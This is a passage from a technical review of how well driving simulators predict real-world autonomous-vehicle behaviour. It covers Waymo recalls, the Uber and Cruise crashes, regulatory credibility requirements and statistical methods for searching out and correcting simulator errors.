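Developers also use simulation to compare two systems. The comparison can be right even if the result for each system is unreliable, as long as the simulator is wrong about both in the same way. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026) describe the opposite case, which they call a *performance flip*, where the driving policy that ranks first in simulation does worse than the other policies on the physical car.

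They attribute this to optimisation exploiting errors in the simulator. If the simulated tyres grip too smoothly, training will favour a policy that depends on that grip. An adversarial search can exploit such errors too, because it is scored on causing crashes, and a crash caused by a simulator flaw counts as much as one caused by a fault in the driving software.

Maghsoumi and Fallah divide the causes of differences between simulated and physical results into physics, sensing and execution, which covers computing time and scheduling. Simulators often assume that the software responds at fixed intervals, but on a real car the delay varies from one cycle to the next. At 20 m/s, a car travels one metre in 50 milliseconds and four metres in 200, so a rare long delay can matter more than the average delay. They recommend adding progressively larger delays and more sensor noise to the simulation.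 A controller whose performance collapses after a small increase is unlikely to work on a physical vehicle.

The paper has no new measurements, but in the four-mode study, two systems swapped order between simulation and reality on the hard course. In simulation, the modular system ranked first, with no failures in eight runs, and Dave-2 ranked last, with five failures in five. In reality, Dave-2 had no failures and the modular system had four in eight. A team choosing between them from the simulated results would have picked the one that failed more often on the real course.

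Stocco and colleagues, by contrast, found the same ranking in simulation and in reality. Under image corruption, average severity was lowest for Dave-2, followed by Chauffeur and then Epoch. Under adversarial attack, it was lowest for Chauffeur, followed by Epoch and then Dave-2. All three systems were camera-based steering networks, so errors in the simulated images probably affected them in similar ways. The systems whose order flipped used different sensors. A simulator may therefore be more reliable for comparing two releases of the same software than for comparing different designs, though two small studies are weak evidence for this.

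### How often researchers check the verdict

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues screened 3,186 candidates and mapped 235 peer-reviewed studies of the reality gap published since 2018, recording how each supported its claims. Of the 235 studies, 222 reported some kind of validation or measurement, and 132 compared simulation with reality directly or under matched conditions.

The studies also varied in what they used as a reference. In 55 of them, the road scene, the sensing and the vehicle's control were all real, and 50 of these involved experiments with physical vehicles or hardware. Another 49 had a real scene and real sensing but no vehicle control, which is typical of comparisons with recorded images. Such a comparison can show that a simulated camera image looks right, but not whether the car would brake in time. In 40 studies, the reference included none of the three.

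Most studies measured something other than the test verdict:

| What the study measured | Studies out of 235 |
|---|---|
| Sensor or perception output | 107 |
| Driving behaviour or trajectories | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics | 37 |
| Safety outcomes of any kind | 34 |
| Collision or crash rate | 26 |
| Pass/fail or disengagement rate | 8 |

The studies in the last two rows are among the 34 that measured safety outcomes, and a study can appear in more than one row. Full-size vehicles appeared in 76 studies and small-scale vehicles or robots in nine, so a shortage of real cars does not explain why so few studies report verdicts.

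Only 61 studies used more than one of the four main kinds of measurement (sensing, behaviour, dynamics and safety), and three used all four. Even those studies might not show that an error in one of these areas caused a change in another. A small timing error could turn a passed test into a crash if the car was already braking late. A sharper simulated image could leave the car's behaviour unchanged. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues couldn't determine from their data how many studies traced an error through to the test's pass-or-fail result.

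Outsiders will find it hard to fill the gap from existing work because 188 of the studies released no code, data or other material. The mapping excludes industrial reports and anything without verifiable peer review. Companies may therefore have large private records of simulated tests and matching track runs that it does not cover.

The mapping calls for benchmarks that pair simulated and physical runs, report all four combinations of pass and fail, and separate routine scenarios from those close to a failure. This would take considerable work with full-size vehicles. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of simulated passes fail on the track would require re-running 299 randomly chosen passes without a failure. At the pace of the GoMentum tests, with half of each day spent on setup, that would take eight people about 12 days for one scenario and one software version.

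## Evidence from vehicles on public roads

Public roads expose cars to situations that nobody thought to set up in track tests. When a car sold or operated in the US has a safety defect, its maker must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, even if the repair is only a software update. Waymo's recent reports on school buses, construction zones and floods explain what went wrong but don't mention simulation. Readers therefore have to infer from the fault itself whether the simulator lacked the situation, computed it wrongly or tested the car against the wrong requirement.

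### Tempe and San Francisco

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's logs. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". Each change discarded the record of her movement, so the software had little basis for predicting that she would walk into the lane. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid needless stops, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

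The NTSB found that Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. If Uber's testers made the same assumption, their simulated pedestrians would have used crosswalks too, and an adversarial search could not have found the fault. It is unclear whether Uber had simulated such a crossing before the crash. Afterward, Uber was able to test the situation by running a revised version of the software on the recorded sensor data. The revised version would have begun braking about four seconds before the impact.

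The Cruise crash of October 2023 illustrates a different omission, harm that follows the first collision. In San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Falsification usually stops at the first violation, so even a search in a perfect simulator could have recorded the robotaxi's initial impact and never computed the dragging. A requirement that rewards pulling over after a minor collision, which is usually sensible, would also count the manoeuvre as a success.

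### Restarting beside a school bus

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped until the bus driver withdraws the signals. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that some of its cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early.

The fault came from two features that had not caused it separately. Waymo's software was already designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus and moved the car to clear the path.

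Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September its field monitoring detected the first known case, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company rolled out a fix between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation". It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

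This fault doesn't depend on tyre friction or realistic camera images. A crude simulator could have produced it, provided that it ran the complete planning software and that the simulated bus behaved in a way that triggered the wrong prediction. The test would also have had to last long enough, and the requirement would have had to cover the restart. Here are two possible requirements, written for illustration in signal temporal logic, where $v$ is the car's speed in m/s and "bus" means that the stop signals are on:

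$$F_{[0,5]}(v \le 0.1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad F_{[0,5]}\big((v \le 0.1)\ U_{[0,60]}\ \neg\text{bus}\big)$$

The left formula requires the car to stop within five seconds. The right formula requires it to stop and stay stopped until the signals go off. A car that stops after three seconds and drives away after ten, while the lights are still flashing, satisfies the left formula but violates the right one. The car in the 22 September case never stopped, so it would have violated both. Waymo has not published the requirement it used, so a missing scenario, an unrealistic bus and a weak requirement all remain possible explanations.

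The behaviour appeared with one release, so Waymo could also have found it by running the old and new software through the same school-bus scenes and comparing the results, as in differential adaptive stress testing. This works only if the scenes include a bus that stays stopped for a while.

The fix may not have been enough. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the reported school-bus incidents had happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The NTSB is also investigating an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, about two months after the rollout of the fix ended.

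Those later incidents could mean that validation missed a remaining version of the same fault, or that other faults lead to the same violation. The original complaint, as described in NHTSA's letter, concerned a car that came out of a side street to the right of the bus and passed in front of it. US school buses have their stop arm on the left, so a car in that position may have a poor view of it. A simulator that gave the planner the bus's state directly ("bus stopped, signals on") would hide any perception error. NHTSA has yet to determine the causes.

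### Closed freeway lanes, twice

Between 11 April and 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones at least 13 times. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of events. In Phoenix, six cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction. On 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to its software giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

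These two explanations call for different simulators. Testing whether the car recognises cones and signs requires realistic sensor data, including data for the odd layouts that road crews leave at night. Software that never detects the cones would still pass in a simulator that supplies the true position of every object. The wrong ordering of priorities could appear in that simpler simulator, but only if a scenario puts cones and another hazard in the car's way together. Waymo does not say how many of the seven cars had each problem.

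Waymo stopped freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, rank them above other hazards and slow the car when it might be inside one. The company also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and give cars more remote assistance.

The incursions resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, citing the recall documents. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, noting that the latest incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions for May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone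 incidents*). Waymo then suspended freeway service elsewhere and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents and was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

Whatever tests Waymo ran in June made it confident enough to return to freeways, and that confidence was misplaced. If the evidence came partly from simulation, this is a case of simulation giving false confidence about driving on public roads. Alternatively, the tests may have correctly shown that the May faults were gone, and the autumn events may have had other causes. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that on 6 November a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, an incident that hardly resembles the others.

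### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross "and proceeded at reduced speed". WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into a creek and that crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water in the same city on 4 April, but the recall report's chronology does not include that event.

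The car perceived the water well enough to slow down, but its software responded wrongly. On faster roads, it could slow for possible deep water without stopping. Waymo does not say why, but the reason may be that stopping in a 40 mph lane is itself dangerous and most standing water is shallow.

To reveal this fault, a simulator has to compute what water does to a car. DriveFuzz, for example, models puddles as patches of low friction, so a car can't float away in one. If a flood changes only the camera image, the simulated car slows, drives through and arrives on time. The run would also satisfy a requirement that forbids collisions, since the car touches no object. A team would have to either model the depth and force of the water or write a rule that forbids entering deep water whatever the outcome. The rule takes much less work, but the team has to anticipate the hazard to write it.

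On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It applied similar restrictions to freeways in November. Such restrictions protect passengers without repairs to the driving software or the simulator.

Another recall that November involved a Waymo that obeyed a police officer directing traffic, lost sight of the officer behind an obstruction, and had a collision. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* gives few further details. A simulated scenario in which the officer is always visible would not have tested for this fault. Adding more parameters to the search might not have either, unless one of them placed an obstruction between the officer and the car.

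### Waymo's reconstructions and collision tests

Waymo's published simulation studies mostly concern a different kind of danger. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, rebuilt 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. Depending on whom it replaced, this gave 91 simulations:

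| Role of the replaced driver | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Had to respond to it | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle struck the Waymo from behind. The perfect score in the top row is less informative than it looks, because many fatal crashes begin with somebody speeding or running a red light, and software that obeys the law will not start those. The 39 responses are a harder test, though their results depend on the reconstruction of the other driver's actions.

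A 2022 follow-up added a better comparison, a model of a human driver who is never impaired and always watches the conflict. In reconstructions where the driver had to respond, this model avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75%.

Waymo uses the same reference driver in its routine tests, which Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) describe in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. Engineers collect dangerous situations from human crash records, Waymo's own driving and expert knowledge of the service area. They simulate these situations using sensor data that is either simulated or recorded on a test track or on the road. The software must do at least as well as the reference driver on collisions and on the risk of serious injury.

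By design, the programme covers conflicts that other road users start and that need an urgent evasive manoeuvre. In the school-bus, construction-zone and flood cases, the Waymo vehicle drove where it should have stopped or stayed out, without another road user starting a conflict. Waymo would therefore have needed other tests to find these faults, even with a perfect result in collision avoidance testing. Reconstructed human crashes have a similar limit, because they sample situations in which people fail, and few human drivers pass a school bus out of concern that they are blocking it.

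Collision avoidance is relevant to the crash on 23 January 2026 in which a Waymo struck a child near a Santa Monica school. According to the NHTSA summary, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. Waymo said, as reported in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026), that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at a considerably higher speed.

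This comparison depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. By a rough calculation, braking from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.2 metres with a friction coefficient of 0.8. A driver who began braking 0.2 seconds later than the Waymo would have hit the child at about 12 mph, and one who began half a second later would have hit the child at 17 mph. The claim is plausible, since people react more slowly than that. But if the simulated human starts at the Waymo's own speed, as "in the same situation" suggests, the comparison leaves out a careful driver who would have gone slower past double-parked cars at school drop-off time. Until NHTSA reports on its investigation of the incident, Waymo's simulation is the main published basis for the comparison.

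### Crash rates and what they can show

Waymo's 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles is the strongest evidence any developer has for its system as a whole. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company's safety chief, in a statement on the recall, also claimed a twelvefold reduction in injury crashes involving pedestrians. An outside analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that crashes per million miles were falling, even though the number of accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

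Such a percentage is less precise for severe crashes because there are fewer of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers would have had 60 severe crashes over the same miles and the fleet had three. The reduction is 95%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 99% if the human figure is treated as known.

That interval assumes that crashes are independent. A fleet running the same software can repeat an error several times in one night, as happened with the five incursions on 19 April and the seven on 18 May. If serious crashes clustered in this way, the true uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives.

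The recalls are consistent with the low crash rate. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the autumn lane closures, so neither adds to a count of injuries. A car that passes a school bus when no child is crossing causes no harm, but over enough miles the same fault would injure someone.

The crash rate also cannot show how well the simulator works, because Waymo's record is the joint result of its sensors, its software, cautious choices about where and when to drive, remote assistance, road tests with specialists behind the wheel, field monitoring and simulation. Every car gets all of these, so there is no comparison group. A company with a mediocre simulator and excellent field monitoring could have the same crash rate as one with an excellent simulator and mediocre monitoring, particularly if the first company withdraws from freeways or flood-prone streets whenever trouble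 appears. In the school-bus case, field monitoring picked up the first known event within weeks of deployment, after whatever tests preceded the release had failed to catch the fault.

A more useful record for judging the simulator would list every serious fault found in a release and the method that found it. For faults found on the road, it would also show whether they appear when re-run in the simulator version the company used before deployment. A fault that appears was missed because the tests lacked the scenario or the requirement, and one that does not appear means the simulator was wrong. Waymo may well run this check internally, but its recall reports do not include the result.

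### What regulators ask of a simulator

European regulators do ask for evidence about the simulator. The EU's regulation on automated driving systems, 2022/1426, lets manufacturers use simulation to support an approval on condition that they demonstrate the credibility of their "virtual toolchain", which means the simulator with all its component models and data. The assessment, in outline, has these steps:

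1. The manufacturer documents how it manages the toolchain: the versions, the origin of the data, and the competence of the people who build and use it.
2. It states what the simulation is for, which assumptions and limits apply, and how serious the consequences of an error would be.
3. It *verifies* the toolchain, checking that the code computes the intended equations, that numerical errors are small, and which inputs affect the results most.
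4. It *validates* the toolchain against physical tests, using chosen measures of performance and a stated threshold for acceptable agreement.
5. It characterises the remaining uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the models.

The approval authority then audits this evidence and can have tests run to check it. The approach follows guidelines developed by a United Nations working party on automated vehicles. Their criteria for assessing a simulation are its capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. The same working party approved a draft global regulation on automated driving in January 2026, built around a safety case and audits of the manufacturer's safety management.

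Validation provides an independent check on the simulator because the manufacturer has to bring in measurements from outside it. It would catch the friction error in the wet-road example if the physical tests included a wet road. If the tests took place only on dry asphalt, the toolchain could match them closely and pass, and its stated limits should then exclude rain. A careful auditor can enforce that limit because the effect of friction is well known. Enforcing a limit is harder when the simulator omits something that nobody has listed, such as the force of floodwater or a bus whose behaviour confuses the prediction software.

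The European threshold also applies to whatever quantity the manufacturer chose to compare. Agreement on speed, and on position to within a few centimetres, is good evidence about most runs, but the track studies found that simulated and physical verdicts can differ when the margin is small. Uncertainty characterisation serves the same purpose as the error bound $\varepsilon$ and has the same weakness, because physical tests give only the largest error seen so far, and the true maximum may be larger.

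Most of the recent freeway incidents happened in California. The state's DMV told Waymo that the ban will last until the company shows that it has taken effective corrective action, with evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The department's public statement does not specify how much of that evidence may come from simulation. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

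## Searches aimed at the simulator's own errors

A manufacturer that validates its simulator against physical tests has to choose which tests to run. It could re-run the crashes found by a falsification search, but that search selects scenarios where the driving software fails in the simulator, which aren't necessarily those where the simulator is likely to be wrong. To look for simulator errors directly, engineers can search for scenarios where the simulator's results differ from those of a second system.

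### Two objectives for the braking test

Falsification looks for the input $x$ with the lowest robustness value in the simulator $f$. A discrepancy search also needs a *reference* $g$, such as a more detailed simulator or a real vehicle, and looks for the input on which the two differ most:

$$\max_x\ d\big(f(x),\, g(x)\big)$$

where $d$ is a chosen measure of the distance between two runs.

The two objectives lead to different tests in the wet-road example, where the simulator assumes a friction coefficient of 0.8 and the real road has 0.5. Suppose the search can vary the car's speed between 5 and 30 m/s and the obstacle's distance between 5 and 100 metres. A falsification search selects the highest speed and the nearest obstacle. The car crashes both in simulation and in the re-run on the real road, so the simulator looks accurate.

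A search for the largest difference in stopping distance also picks 30 m/s, because at that speed the simulated car stops in 57.3 metres while the real one needs 91.7. The obstacle does not affect how far a braking car travels, so the result does not depend on it. The team could therefore run this test on an empty track, which is much safer than re-running a crash.

A large discrepancy does not always change the verdict, however. To find false confidence, the search can look for inputs on which the simulated car passes comfortably and the real car fails badly:

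$$\max_x\ \min\big(\rho_{\text{sim}}(x),\, -\rho_{\text{real}}(x)\big)$$

This is positive only when the simulator passes a test that the real car fails. If $\rho$ is the distance left in front of the obstacle, or the shortfall when the car can't stop in time, the search chooses a speed of 30 m/s and an obstacle 74.5 metres away. The simulated car stops with 17.2 metres to spare, while the real car hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s (47 km/h). MultiSim, which searches in several simulators at once, does roughly the opposite, because it favours failures on which its simulators agree.

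### Conformance testing as falsification

Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, showed that existing falsification tools can search for discrepancies between two systems, a Model and its Implementation. They count the two as close if every output of one has a counterpart in the other within $\tau$ seconds and a distance of $\varepsilon$. This looser kind of conformance lets events swap order. If the systems have modes that testers can observe, such as gears, the matching points must also come after the same number of mode changes.

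The method has five steps:

1. Give both systems the same starting conditions and the same input, and treat the pair as one system with two sets of outputs.
2. For each moment in one run, find the distance to the nearest output of the other run within $\tau$ seconds. Do the same with the roles swapped.
3. Take the largest of these distances and subtract it from $\varepsilon$. The result is the robustness value of the requirement "the two systems are close".
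4. Let a falsification tool minimise that value over all inputs, which is the same as maximising the distance. A negative value means the tool has found an input on which the systems differ by more than $\varepsilon$.
5. Raise $\varepsilon$ if the tool found such an input and lower it if not, halving the interval each time, to approach the smallest $\varepsilon$ that survives the search.

Abbas and colleagues compare the Implementation with the Model, rather than with the original requirement, because some requirements exist only in plain-language test plans and nobody has specified most of what a complex system does. An Implementation can meet every written requirement and still behave in an undesirable way that the Model does not.

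They ran the search with S-TaLiRo on three pairs of systems. In one, the Model was a simple model of a car's automatic transmission and the Implementation was a much more detailed commercial engine simulator. The search varied the throttle over 104 seconds and compared engine speed and vehicle speed. With $\tau$ at 0.0005 seconds, the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which the search found no violation was about 4.88. If that figure applied to AT1, the speed requirement on a similar transmission, it would be far too large to confirm either of the two verdicts worked through earlier.

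In another experiment, a requirement about modes replaced the general measure of closeness. The Model had 16 modes, each with its own equations of motion, and 15 altered copies served as Implementations. Whenever the two systems were in different modes, they had to be back in the same mode within half a second. Every alteration was tried in 20 searches of up to 500 tests:

| What the team altered | Copies | Searches that found a violation | Average tests needed |
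|---|---|---|---|
| Equations of motion | 9 | 13 to 20 of 20 | 1.15 to 181 |
| Vertical boundaries between modes | 3 | 20 of 20 | 1 |
| Horizontal boundaries between modes | 3 | 0 of 20 | – |

A designer can use such results to decide where accuracy is worth the effort. Here the vertical boundaries need to be set carefully, but errors of the size tested are acceptable in the horizontal ones. A team with a driving simulator could use the same method to learn whether accuracy matters more for tyre friction or brake delay.

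The study used only software Implementations, so it did not measure a reality gap. The method needs only the Implementation's outputs, so the Implementation could be a real car. As with the Skorokhod distance, though, the transfer result needs an upper bound on the difference, and the largest difference a search finds does not provide one.

### How ARIsTEO corrects a surrogate

A slow simulator can serve as the reference for a fast approximation. *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) presents ARIsTEO, a tool for this situation. The paper's main example is an industrial satellite model that takes about 84 minutes to simulate 24 hours of flight. The satellite's orientation is required to stay within 2 degrees of its target throughout.

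The tool borrows its structure from *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, a technique for proving properties of large systems by working on simplified versions of them:

1. ARIsTEO runs the original model on one input and fits a surrogate to the result. The surrogate is an equation that predicts the next output from recent inputs and outputs. One satellite run is enough for a first fit because it contains about 2.8 million time steps.
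2. S-TaLiRo searches the surrogate for a failure. This can take hundreds of simulations, but each is cheap.
3. ARIsTEO runs the failing input on the original model.
4. If the original model fails too, the search is over. If it does not, the failure was spurious, so ARIsTEO adds the new run to its data, refits the equation and returns to step 2.

Menghi and colleagues compared ARIsTEO with S-TaLiRo run directly on the original model. They used five small public models and repeated each search 100 times. They set the budgets to what each tool could complete in the same amount of time if the model were as slow as the satellite model. This gave ARIsTEO 5 to 15 rounds and S-TaLiRo 7 to 19 simulations. The table shows success rates averaged over six budgets.

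| Model | ARIsTEO | S-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | 95% | 8% |
| Engine fuel control | 100% | 85% |
| Health-care model | 31% | 12% |
| Smart-home model, version 1 | 6% | 6% |
| Smart-home model, version 2 | 7% | 8% |

The mean success rate was 48% for ARIsTEO and 24% for S-TaLiRo. The reported gain of 23.9% is in percentage points, so ARIsTEO found about twice as many violations. It did no better than S-TaLiRo on the smart-home models, which have more outputs to predict and shorter runs to learn from. Menghi and colleagues report that ARIsTEO was 31% faster on average, but they calculated the times from the satellite's running times rather than measuring them.

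On the satellite, ARIsTEO found a violation in its first round, after about four hours, for every combination of requirement and input range. S-TaLiRo found none in four hours on the two strictest requirements. The comparison is lopsided because one S-TaLiRo iteration took about 2.3 hours on average, and hardly any search succeeds in two attempts, but it does show why a surrogate is useful when simulations are this slow.

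The loop runs the original model only on inputs that fail in the surrogate. If the surrogate wrongly predicts a failure, step 3 exposes the error and step 4 corrects it. If the surrogate wrongly predicts a pass, the loop doesn't run the original model on that input, so the error goes undetected. Refitting changes the whole equation and may fix such an error by chance, but no step checks for it.

This hardly matters to someone who wants one genuine failure of the original model, but it matters a great deal when the driving simulator replaces the surrogate and a real car replaces the original model. In the wet-road example, the loop would stop at the first crash that the real car reproduced and leave the friction error uncorrected. To find that error, a team would have to use some of its track runs to test scenarios that the car passes in simulation.

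### Searching across simulators of different accuracy

ARIsTEO always moves from the surrogate to the original model. *Multi-fidelity* methods choose which simulator to run at every step, from a set that ranges from cheap and crude to slow and detailed. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, do this with Bayesian optimisation. They model the robustness value in the more detailed simulator, number $i$, as

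$$\rho^{i}(x) = \eta_i\,\rho^{i-1}(x) + \rho^{i}_{\text{gap}}(x)$$

where $\rho^{i-1}$ is the value in the next cheaper simulator, $\eta_i$ is a constant and $\rho_{\text{gap}}$ is a Gaussian process that represents the remaining difference. The algorithm therefore learns a map of the discrepancy while it searches for failures.

If the dry-road simulator were the low-fidelity source and a wet track the high-fidelity one, $\eta$ would be 1 and the gap at 15 m/s would be −8.6 metres for every obstacle distance. The algorithm could learn this gap from a few track runs at that speed. It could then predict a crash at 20 metres, where the car passes in the simulator, without a track run at that distance.

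The algorithm chooses its next run by scoring every combination of input and simulator. The score is the estimated reduction in uncertainty about the worst input, divided by the computation the run requires. The algorithm may therefore recheck a simulated pass in the detailed simulator if the gap between the simulators is uncertain enough at that input.

Shahrooei and colleagues tested the method on a pole balanced on a cart, a lunar lander and three driving tasks: a highway, a merge and a roundabout. Compared with Bayesian optimisation in the most detailed simulator alone, it reduced the computation needed for each confirmed counterexample by 3% to 70% across the tasks, and by 18% to 26% on the highway. When the method used two simulators on the highway, it made 89% of its runs in the less detailed one. Searching only in the less detailed simulators produced more false alarms. On the highway,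 the share of counterexamples that the most detailed simulator confirmed was about 12% higher with the method than with such a search.

Even the most detailed of these simulators are fairly simple. The best highway simulator computes 15 steps per second and has 25 cars, compared with 11 steps and 23 cars in the crudest. It also gives the driving software perfect readings of other cars' positions and speeds, whereas the cruder versions add noise, as real sensors do. In the merge and roundabout scenarios, the versions differ mainly in how aggressively the other drivers behave. The experiments therefore show that a search can save money by moving between simulators, but not that doing so brings its results closer to real driving.

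A physical system can be one of the levels. Shahrooei and colleagues cite earlier work by Marco and others, who combined simulations with physical experiments in Bayesian optimisation to tune a controller rather than to make it fail.

### Combining a few real runs with many simulated ones

Finding the worst disagreement doesn't tell a team how the car performs on average. To estimate the average, the team can measure the simulator's errors on a small sample of real runs and use them to correct the results of a large sample of simulated runs. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, mostly at NVIDIA) adapts *control variates*, a standard statistical technique, to do this.

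The team makes $n$ real runs and simulates the same $n$ scenarios, which gives pairs of results $F_i$ (real) and $G_i$ (simulated). It then simulates $k$ further scenarios, with results $G'_j$. The estimate of the real average is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(F_i - \beta G_i\big) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

where $\beta$ reflects how strongly the real result tends to change with the simulated one.

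In an example with invented numbers, a team measures how close a car comes to a pedestrian. The average is 4.0 metres in 100 track runs and 5.0 in simulations of the same scenarios. In 10,000 further simulated scenarios, the average is 5.5. With $\beta = 0.8$, the estimate is $4.0 - 0.8 \times 5.0 + 0.8 \times 5.5 = 4.4$ metres. The 100 track scenarios happened to be harder than usual, with a simulated average half a metre lower, so the formula raises the track average by 0.4 metres. The simulator overstates the distance by one metre, but this error appears in both simulated averages and cancels out.

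The gain in precision depends on the correlation $r$ between real and simulated results. At the best value of $\beta$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,r^2\right)\mathrm{Var}(F)$$

Suppose the real distances have a standard deviation of 2 metres. The 100 track runs alone give a standard error of 0.20 metres. If $r$ is 0.8, adding the simulations reduces the standard error to 0.12 metres, and the team could have reached 0.20 metres with 37 track runs plus the simulations. If $r$ is 0.3, the team would have needed 92 track runs.

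Luo and colleagues also train a model to predict the real result from the simulated result and features of the scenario, which can raise the correlation. The training pairs can't be reused in the estimate. By the variance formula, a team that trained on half of its 100 pairs would need to raise $r$ from 0.8 to about 0.91 to keep the same variance. Training on data from elsewhere avoids this loss if the learned relationship still holds for the team's own scenarios.

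Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed a similar method for robot arms called SureSim. It fixes $\beta$ at 1 and produces confidence intervals that are valid for small samples, whatever the distribution of the data. In their experiments, it reduced the number of physical trials needed for a given precision by 20% to 25%. In one case, the gap between simulation and reality was so large that the simulations gave no benefit. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same type of estimator to fine manipulation, with simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones.

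These savings apply to averages, and Luo and colleagues state that rare, severe outcomes need separate methods. Suppose the real car fails in one scenario in 1,000. A sample of 100 track runs then has a 90% chance of containing no failure. If the paired simulations also contain none, the correction is zero, and with $\beta = 1$ the estimated failure rate equals the simulator's.

Both methods also need the real runs to be a random sample of the scenarios whose average the team wants to estimate. If the team instead runs the scenarios that an adversarial search ranks highest, it will measure the simulator's error on those scenarios, and the correction may be wrong for ordinary ones. A team with a limited number of track runs therefore has to divide them between random runs, which it can use to estimate the average, and chosen runs, which are more likely to reveal a particular flaw.

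### What each real run costs

One search in the 16-mode experiment could use up to 500 tests, which would take a full-size car 20 days at the pace of the GoMentum track tests (about 25 runs a day, including setup). ARIsTEO's 5 to 15 rounds would fit in one day.

The need to repeat runs makes a discrepancy search on a real car even more expensive. In the GoMentum case M3, the first run was unsafe, but two more with the same nominal settings were safe. An optimiser that treated the first run as exact would register a large simulator error and spend its next runs nearby. The error might be real, but the team would need several runs of each setting to know.

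Real-world tests also risk injury or damage, since a search that maximises disagreement often selects extreme speeds and slippery surfaces. Testing one part of the simulation at a time reduces this risk. For example, stopping distance can be measured without a pedestrian, and a discrepancy search over steering commands could be used to find errors in the simulated turning radius at low speed in an empty car park.

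Searches for a simulator's own errors compete for attention with attempts to make simulators more realistic, which are the subject of 76% of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped. A more realistic simulator may have fewer errors, but its users still need to know where the remaining ones are.

### Variables that nobody included

A search can only vary the quantities it has been given. If the test track is always dry, a discrepancy search over speed and obstacle distance cannot find errors in how the simulator models friction on a wet road. To find them, the team has to think of water as a factor, add a "wetness" parameter to the simulator, and wet the track.

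Driving logs offer a partial remedy, because real roads vary in ways that nobody chose. An engineer can start the simulator from a recorded state, apply the steering and braking commands that the real car received, and compare the predicted state a second later with the recorded one. The difference is a *residual*. If the residuals are small on most days but large on rainy ones, the simulator is missing something about rain, even if it has no parameter for rain. The prediction has to cover a short period, because small errors accumulate over a long run and their sources become hard to identify.

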